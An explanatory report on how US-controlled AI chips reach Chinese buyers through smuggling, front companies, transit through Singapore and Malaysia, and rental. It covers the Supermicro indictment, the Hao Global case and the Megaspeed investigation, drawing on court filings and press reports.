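# How Controlled AI Chips Reach Restricted Buyers: Smuggling, Diversion and Other Evasion of Export Controls

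## What the chip rules forbid and how an AI server is sold

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train and run large AI models, the servers that hold those processors, and the memory and machines used to make them. China is the main target, though the rules also restrict sales to Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. Chinese companies have still obtained the chips, partly by breaking American law and partly by routes that the law left open at the time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling alone had brought China the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and analysts usually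 measure the others against the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls, decides on licences and pursues violations. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### The goods and the yardstick

BIS decides by arithmetic which chips need a licence. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which took its present form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

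TPP = 2 × (peak trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (length in bits of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of such steps, and the TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 16,000. It performs half as many steps on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Exporting a data-center chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if its performance per unit of chip area is high enough.

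Analysts total shipments of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI counts 60 of the older A100 chips as 19 H100e, which puts one A100 at a TPP of about 5,000, just over the control threshold. Epoch's figures for the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, imply about 2.5 H100e per chip, or a TPP near 40,000. Neither TPP nor H100e accounts for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which matters a good deal when a model is answering users.

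A controlled chip made abroad stays subject to the EAR even after a foreign manufacturer puts it into a board or server (National Law Review, 2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, has had its own entry on the control list since December 2024. The machines that make advanced chips have been controlled since October 2022.

### When a sale needs a licence

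An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export takes a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. Any of these can require a licence, so the rules still apply after a chip is first sold abroad. A Malaysian company that bought a server lawfully still needs permission to send it on to Shenzhen. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but the EAR also cover foreign goods made with American technology or equipment.

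The destination matters first. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to most chip sales to these places, meaning it refuses by default.

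Even before November 2026, the controls also covered sales to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a restricted country, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Sales to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence that sales to an unrelated Singaporean firm did not, which gives the subsidiary a reason to appear unrelated.

BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Because the list works by name, a listed company can try to buy through a newly founded one. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap by extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but it then suspended the change for a year, with the option to extend the suspension beyond 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry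 and Security, 2025). The Pentagon's separate list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military does not by itself block a chip sale. The internet company Tencent has been on that list since January 2025, and the Commerce Department still approved 150,000 chips for it, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

The seller's knowledge matters when the papers name a permitted buyer. A shipment addressed to Shanghai needs a licence whatever the exporter believes. If the shipment is addressed to Kuala Lumpur and ends up in Shanghai, much of the case against the exporter depends on "knowledge", which in the EAR covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a commentary in The Business Times, notes that export law also treats wilful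 avoidance as knowledge. Compliance staff use the term "red flags" for circumstances that should make a seller stop and ask questions, such as a data center that will not say who its customers are.

### How the rules moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed its rules repeatedly, each time changing what Chinese buyers could get lawfully and so what smugglers could charge for. The October 2023 rule took effect on 17 November 2023 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) gives the dates for the package that included the memory control. The two most recent changes are BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and the rule on rented computing power that Morrison Foerster's *BIS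 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses.

| Date | Change | Bearing on evasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Demand for smuggled chips begins | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Wider chip thresholds, more countries | Fewer lawful substitutes | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
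| December 2024 | Controls on HBM; 140 additions to the Entity List | Memory becomes worth smuggling in its own right | *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the earlier rules | China loses its main lawful Nvidia chip | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Washington reverses the H20 restriction; Beijing then restricts H20 imports | Gray-market demand appears to ease at first | Epoch AI |
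| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and its equals | A lawful rival to smuggled H100s and H200s, though not to Blackwells | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies, and for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Narrows the rental route and puts licences on common transit countries | Morrison Foerster |

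The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips almost everywhere in the world, but it never went into operation. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Between those dates, a seller could in practice send H100s or Blackwells to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a licence, as long as the company had no Chinese parent.

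### What China may buy now

According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that American rules allow into China as of early December 2026. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, and total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

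The relaxation covers only exports from the United States, so the H200s are shipped from Taiwan to the United States first, where they are subject to a 25 percent tariff. License applications for re-exports and in-country transfers still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company that holds licensed H200s cannot expect permission to sell them to another Chinese company.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had requested for China, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Approval does not guarantee delivery, because Beijing issues its own import permits case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's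 allowance had to stay outside the mainland. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong suits this purpose because Beijing counts it as outside the mainland and Washington counts it as part of China.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with hers. Chinese buyers reportedly paid roughly $27,000 a chip, so $2.4 billion is about 90,000 chips. Nvidia may have booked most of the Hong Kong stock in another quarter or not yet sold it, or the Hong Kong count may be too high.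 A Chinese company that wants H200s today needs an American licence, a Chinese import permit and a supplier willing to ship, and it cannot lawfully import Blackwell chips.

### From Nvidia to the user

An AI server is a computer that typically holds eight of these chips. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it and packages it with HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds the machine around the chips and sells it directly to large customers and often through a distributor to smaller ones. The buyer may be a company that uses the server itself, but very often it is a cloud operator that installs the server in a data center and rents out its computing power, so the user is whoever signed the rental contract.

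Each seller in this chain deals mainly with the next buyer, and the further a company stands from the user, the more it depends on paperwork that someone else filled in. The real customer can hide at several points:

- At the order, behind a front company, a firm that poses as the customer. US prosecutors had by April 2026 charged several Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion in servers sold to one such buyer. They allege that the buyer could neither store nor use servers in such quantity and that most went on to China through brokers. These are allegations, not findings of a court.
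- At the distributor, which adds another layer of invoices between the server maker and the place of installation. Its own customer may be a reseller with a customer of its own.
- After delivery, when a cloud operator that really did install the machines sells or moves them. The original sale may have been entirely proper, and nothing at the moment of export would have revealed the problem.
- At the rental contract. Here the server stays exactly where the papers put it while a Chinese company uses it over a network, perhaps through an intermediary.

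Officials who visit the data center, in what BIS calls an end-use check, can find that a server is missing, but the visit alone will not show them who is logged in to the servers that are there.

### Smuggling, diversion and legal routes

Smuggling means moving controlled goods to a restricted destination or buyer without the required licence. Diversion is a common form of smuggling in which someone sells the goods as destined for a permitted buyer or country, then sends them to a restricted one. A trader who mislabels a crate of chips and ships it straight from the United States to China is smuggling the chips but not diverting them. Epoch AI defines diversion more broadly, as any departure of a chip from the legitimate supply chain, so by its definition every smuggled chip is also diverted. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington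 think tank, uses "diversion" to mean the loss of supply to American buyers when Nvidia serves Chinese ones.

A legal route is a way of getting chips or computing power that the rules in force at the time did not forbid. One is buying chips before a rule takes effect. Another was buying the H20, of which China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025.

The rules on renting out computing capacity are disputed. BIS had earlier advised that this service fell outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers in Southeast Asia grew on that understanding. In November 2026 BIS said that its October 2023 rule had prohibited exporting chips for such rentals all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with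 open disbelief and Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Unless a court sides with BIS, openly disclosed rentals from before 19 November 2026 should count as legal, since a company could conclude from the agency's own advice that it needed no licence.

### Why resale in China pays

Epoch AI estimates the resale price in China at 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges, though the deals that journalists have described vary more than that. In one, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million at the maker's price sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. Epoch AI values the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case at $2.5 billion, which is about $31,000 a chip, or $250,000 for a server of eight. Reselling at 1.5 to 2 times that price leaves $125,000 to $250,000 per server for the front company, the brokers and the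 carriers to share.

Buyers paid this partly because the lawful alternative was expensive for its performance. The $18 billion of H20s supplied about 220,000 H100e, at roughly $82,000 for each H100's worth of computing. An actual H100 is worth about $25,000 in Epoch AI's cases, so a smuggled one at double that price was still cheaper per calculation. This comparison somewhat overstates the H100's advantage, because the H20's strong point was its memory. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in about three months after Washington restricted the H20 as well in April 2025.

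A licensed H200 at $27,000 should undercut smuggled chips of the same generation wherever Beijing allows its import. It does not affect the price of Blackwell chips, which cannot be lawfully imported into China. Once smuggled chips are in China, dealers can sell them without breaking Chinese law, and most of the legal risk stays with the people who got them there.

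## Front companies that buy servers for hidden customers

A markup of $125,000 or more per server easily covers the cost of a front company. A broker finds or sets up a company that can order without a licence. This company orders the servers, declares in writing that it will use them itself, pays the seller and takes delivery somewhere outside China. Then it repacks the servers and ships them on. To keep buying, it also has to persuade the seller, and sometimes US officials, that it still has them.

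The written declaration is usually an end-user certification, a signed form that names the user of the goods. It shifts much of the legal risk from the seller to the signer, because the case against a seller depends largely on what the seller knew.

Some front companies are shells, registered firms with almost no staff, assets or business. Others have an office and a business of their own, which makes a large order more believable. The front company in the largest American case seems to have been the second kind, if the press has identified it correctly.

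### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men associated with Supermicro, the Californian server maker, charging each with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Prosecutors describe Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in the Taiwan office, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

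The Justice Department summarizes its case in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no jury has heard the case against the other two, so the claims about them below are allegations.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. BIS widened its chip controls that month. Liaw and Chang, two senior people at Supermicro, allegedly worked with brokers whose customers were in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers from Supermicro. Supermicro had to approve each allocation internally, so the defendants and Company-1's executives produced records and messages that showed Company-1 as the end user.

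Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A genuine sale could have taken the same path up to that point. Company-1 then had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The participants used encrypted messaging apps to decide how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep Supermicro's compliance team from finding out.

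Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted goods. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only figure they give for the diversion is at least $510 million, for US-assembled servers sent between late April and mid-May 2025. At roughly $250,000 a server, that is about 2,000 machines in around three weeks. Company-1 accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

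Buyers probably rushed in the spring of 2025 to get ahead of a new licence requirement. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) points out that the United States was about to require licences for AI chips bound for Thailand under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it dropped in May. A front company is useful only while its own country can buy without a licence, so its controllers had a strong reason to order as much as they could before the deadline.

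### How the servers passed inspection

Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024, and the account's rapid growth worried Supermicro's compliance staff. They audited Company-1 and paused shipments in October, briefly paused shipments again in April 2025, and ordered another review that summer. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close summary of the indictment, describes how Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of Supermicro's auditors in August 2025, according to the indictment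 as Bloomberg reports it.

The leases could satisfy a document review, but the defendants needed hardware to show during the August visit, and the real servers were already in China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases.

An auditor in a warehouse can count boxes, look at the machines and compare serial numbers with the invoices, but a replica with the right sticker passes all of those checks. Switching it on would expose it, but nobody expects a stored server to be running. Claiming to store the machines was therefore safer than claiming to use them, and the claim also explained why so many expensive computers were idle.

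Several days after the August audit, BIS asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1, and the request was still in force when prosecutors wrote the indictment. In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection, a type of end-use check it calls a post-shipment verification. Before the inspection, Sun and an unnamed broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro cartons. Surveillance cameras filmed them. During the inspection Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer, according to the indictment.

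Accounts of how the hair dryer was used differ. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes workers moving the serial numbers from the real servers to the dummies. The Justice Department says only that the two men removed and attached stickers on the boxes and the dummies. By December, the staging could at most have protected the people involved, because BIS had asked Supermicro four months earlier to stop supplying Company-1.

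### The identity of Company-1

Prosecutors have not publicly named the buyer. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2026 that it was OBON, a company in Bangkok, and that some of the servers had gone to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing at the time. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose listed telephone number no longer worked.

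Bloomberg also had trade data, which are firmer evidence than its anonymous sources. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, rose in April and May 2025, and slowed again before the August audit. Each change matches Company-1's history in the indictment. This is good circumstantial evidence that OBON is Company-1, but it is well short of proof. Tom's Hardware nonetheless treats the identification as established fact.

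OBON also had a believable reason to buy Nvidia servers. In May 2024 it announced that it would install them in a small data center in Bangkok and use them to launch Siam AI, a cloud company that later became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, had run OBON until at least that month. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and that Siam AI had no part in any smuggling. Prosecutors have charged neither him nor Siam AI. Sellers have less reason to question an order from a firm with a public AI project than one from an unknown company. A similar difficulty arises with two Nvidia partners in Singapore that governments have scrutinised over alleged trade violations.

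### Where the case stands

| Person or firm | Legal status | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; free on a $5 million bond; awaiting trial | October 2026 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Charged; a fugitive | October 2026 |
| Supermicro | Not a defendant | October 2026 |
| OBON | Named by Bloomberg's sources; not publicly accused by US authorities | May 2026 |
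| Alibaba | Named by Bloomberg's sources; not publicly accused by US authorities; denies involvement | May 2026 |

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He had pleaded not guilty earlier in the year. Three of his four counts are the conspiracies charged in the March indictment, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. His plea settles only his own guilt, and prosecutors will have to prove separately what Liaw and Chang knew or did.

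The date of Liaw's trial is uncertain. The judge first set it for 2 November 2026, and Tom's Hardware still gave that date after Sun's plea. On 26 October, Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial had moved to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to the defence. The report is specific and plausible but uncorroborated. If it is right, a grand jury was still seeking evidence from the company months after the indictment, although a subpoena does not make its recipient a suspect.

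Reports on Chang also conflict. Bloomberg wrote in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin reported in October that he had not appeared in court, and Tom's Hardware called him a fugitive that month. Bloomberg's report of a plea is probably a mistake.

Supermicro presents itself as a victim of the three men. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors in May that nobody else at the company had taken part. By August the company claimed only that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that Supermicro dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, without saying what they had done.

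### Front companies made for a single purpose

Most front companies in the court files are much smaller, and some are in the United States. A sale between two American firms needs no export licence, so a domestic front company can buy controlled chips openly. It breaks the law when it ships them abroad, and by then the supplier has been paid and can no longer see where the goods go.

Hao Global, a company in Sugar Land, Texas, worked this way. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, founded it in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when he began buying Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a vacant office suite and a fake address. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the goods had to stay in the country unless the government licensed their export. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina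 to inspect his first purchase, worth $10.8 million. Thirteen days later the chips left for Singapore with papers labelling them "Computer Servers", and then went on to Hong Kong.

Over about seven months, Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy H100 and H200 chips worth $160.8 million. They paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty, and the court unsealed the case in December 2025.

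Prosecutors charged two other men at about the same time over relabelled chips. They accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers to replace the Nvidia labels on chips with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the workers at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, of helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. In December 2025, both men were in custody awaiting trial.

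The workers in New Jersey allegedly relabelled valuable chips as an obscure product so that the chips could leave the country. Sun and the broker instead put a real manufacturer's labels on worthless replicas to make it seem that valuable machines had never left.

A front company may also be little more than a name on an order. The Justice Department charged a Chinese national and two US citizens in a case where one of the Americans allegedly claimed to be buying for a Thai company when he ordered servers in October 2023. The Californian company that made the chips for 600 of those servers could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 he allegedly tried again on behalf of a second Thai company and signed a certification that it was the end user of 500 servers, but that sale also fell through. The defendants are presumed innocent.

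The final customers in China are seldom named in these cases. According to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, which draws on Bloomberg, four Chinese universities with ties to the People's Liberation Army had obtained restricted Supermicro servers. How the servers reached them is unexplained, and nothing public links them to Company-1.

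### Where the method breaks down

Investigators know about these front companies because each of them failed somewhere, so the cases are better evidence of how fronts get caught than of how often. A front company with clean money and a plausible data center might never come to court. In these cases, money, storage and talkative participants repeatedly gave the fronts away.

A shell company has no money of its own, so its hidden customer must pay before the company can buy servers. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" and was financed by more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). That is nearly all of the $53 million that Hsu paid his supplier. In a Florida indictment,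 the Justice Department alleges that the defendants received over $3.89 million from China in the same way. Some of Hsu's money came from a Hong Kong logistics company to which Gong and Yuan also have alleged ties. The smugglers could replace a firm like Hao Global in a few days, but they seem to have kept the same paymaster, whose transfers connected one front company to the next.

A larger business can mix such payments with its ordinary income. The Justice Department's summary of the Supermicro case does not describe how the Chinese customers paid Company-1. Company-1's own payments for the servers, which passed through banks in New York, are easier to trace.

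Storage is a much bigger problem for a large front company than for a small one. Hsu needed to hold his first chips for less than two weeks. Company-1 wanted its supplier to keep selling to it for two years, so it had to account for the last delivery each time it tried to order more. It bought about 10,000 servers of eight chips each. Each server draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so running them all would have taken about 100 megawatts before cooling. No small data center in Bangkok could have supplied that. The false leases and the dummies were attempts to solve this problem, which grew with each new order.

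They also required more people. The alleged scheme involved brokers, Company-1's executives, a logistics firm and whoever built several thousand replicas. Any of them could have talked, and they also left records. The indictment describes messages participants sent over encrypted apps, and prosecutors in the Thai case had the defendants' text messages.

Sun is the first known participant in the Supermicro scheme to admit guilt. The terms of his deal are secret, so it is unclear whether he will testify against Liaw. His sentencing comes 11 months after his plea and, if Patel has the date right, about six months after Liaw's trial begins. When prosecutors expect a defendant to testify, they commonly ask for him to be sentenced after the trial so that he has a reason to keep his promise.

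## Transit through Singapore and Malaysia

A front company needs an address where the seller can deliver without a licence, and several of the addresses in the American cases were in Southeast Asia. Singapore and Malaysia have drawn the most official attention. Companies tend to order servers in Singapore and receive them in Malaysia.

### Orders in one country, servers in another

Multinational companies often buy equipment through a Singapore office and have it delivered elsewhere. Nvidia used to report sales by the country it billed. By that measure, Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2025 financial year, second only to the United States (The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*). Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's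 revenue (The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*).

The difference raised suspicion in Washington, but it is poor evidence of smuggling, because it would also arise when an American company pays for its Texas servers through Singapore. Nvidia now classifies sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. On that basis, customers from the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98% of its revenue in the 2026 financial year, which leaves at most 2% for Singapore. The billing custom does, however, make a smuggler's order from one country for delivery in another look routine.

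Goods can also pass through Singapore without being imported. Its port and airport have free-trade zones, where traders may land, store and re-export cargo outside the customs territory. The companies that Singapore's police are investigating sent servers through the country to Malaysia without the servers entering the local market, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

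Malaysia is a believable destination for AI chips because many data centers are being built there. By November 2026, its government had approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Many honest companies order thousands of servers for Malaysia, so a smuggler's order can look normal, and a buyer whose servers are still in crates can blame an unfinished building. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said that some parties rented space in local data centers, imported AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) and later re-exported them.

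Chinese customers are too common in Malaysian data centers to be a warning sign. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market, and the law does not require data centers to name their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Many operators could not name them anyway, because in colocation, a common arrangement, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers.

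Until November 2026, most orders from Singapore and Malaysia needed no American licence, and Malaysia still requires no licence to import AI chips. A server could therefore reach a Malaysian data center without any government reviewing the sale.

### Megaspeed

The largest suspected diversion on this route involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating it, and BIS put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. As of early December 2026, the US had made no charges public against the company or its former chief executive, Alice Huang. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

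Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang, her husband Kang Wei and a business partner, Li Ming, acquired the unit and renamed it, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). They were building a network in Southeast Asia to supply computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed told Nvidia that Alibaba was an anchor customer, and in November 2023 it joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority in buying the newest chips. Under BIS's advice at the time, renting servers in Malaysia to Alibaba was lawful.

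*US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) attributes Megaspeed's sudden notoriety partly to press reports that some US authorities suspect the company's Alice Huang of ties to Chinese espionage. Reuters could not verify the suspicion, and Beijing rejects it.

#### The missing chips

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, since its launch, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a summary on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. That made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Crypto News Navigator, drawing on the same investigation, adds that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to begin. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro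 indictment, rushed its orders ahead of the same deadline.

More than half of the hardware Megaspeed imported was from the Blackwell generation. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI interprets Bloomberg's reporting as insinuating that the Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. An Nvidia official replied that Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

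BIS officials who visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 found servers that were supposed to be running still sealed in shipping crates, according to a Tom's Hardware summary of reporting by The New York Times. The servers may have been waiting for a delayed data center or for shipment elsewhere, so the crates don't establish on their own whether the servers were being diverted. Nvidia's warehouse inspections are also weak evidence unless its staff switched the machines on, because Company-1 allegedly used replicas to get past similar visits.

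#### Sales after the "no sell" listing

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments published a chronology of their investigation into Megaspeed, an unusual step while a case is still open. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The same month BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead.

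According to The New York Times, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Bloomberg's customs data partly support this, since they include a batch of Blackwell chips that arrived in November 2025. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If so, Commerce let sales continue to a company it was investigating, and the "no sell" list was not a complete ban.

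In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the commerce secretary to investigate Megaspeed (Senator Tom Cotton's office's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025)). The department had started an investigation at least nine months earlier, and it added the company to the Entity List 13 months after his letter.

#### Two ways to have broken the law

Some of Megaspeed's servers may have been smuggled. The Wall Street Journal reported that servers from the company went to Century Litong, a Shanghai technology company. Century Longteng, a joint venture that Alice Huang and her husband set up in 2021, was a major shareholder in Century Litong until 2024. The Journal's account is the most specific public allegation of a physical shipment, but it is based on the newspaper's own reporting, and no court has examined it.

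Megaspeed's internal records point more towards rental. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that mention $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. That total is not directly comparable with the $4.6 billion of imports, because the approvals also cover deposits, loans and data-center agreements. The largest entries include a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, both for Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

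Both entries work out at about $3.45 million a system. That is far too much for a single server and suggests racks of 72 chips, which Megaspeed advertises. If the systems are racks and the two entries do not overlap, Alibaba's subsidiary had arranged to use about 76,000 Blackwell GPUs in Southeast Asia. According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, the records do not identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

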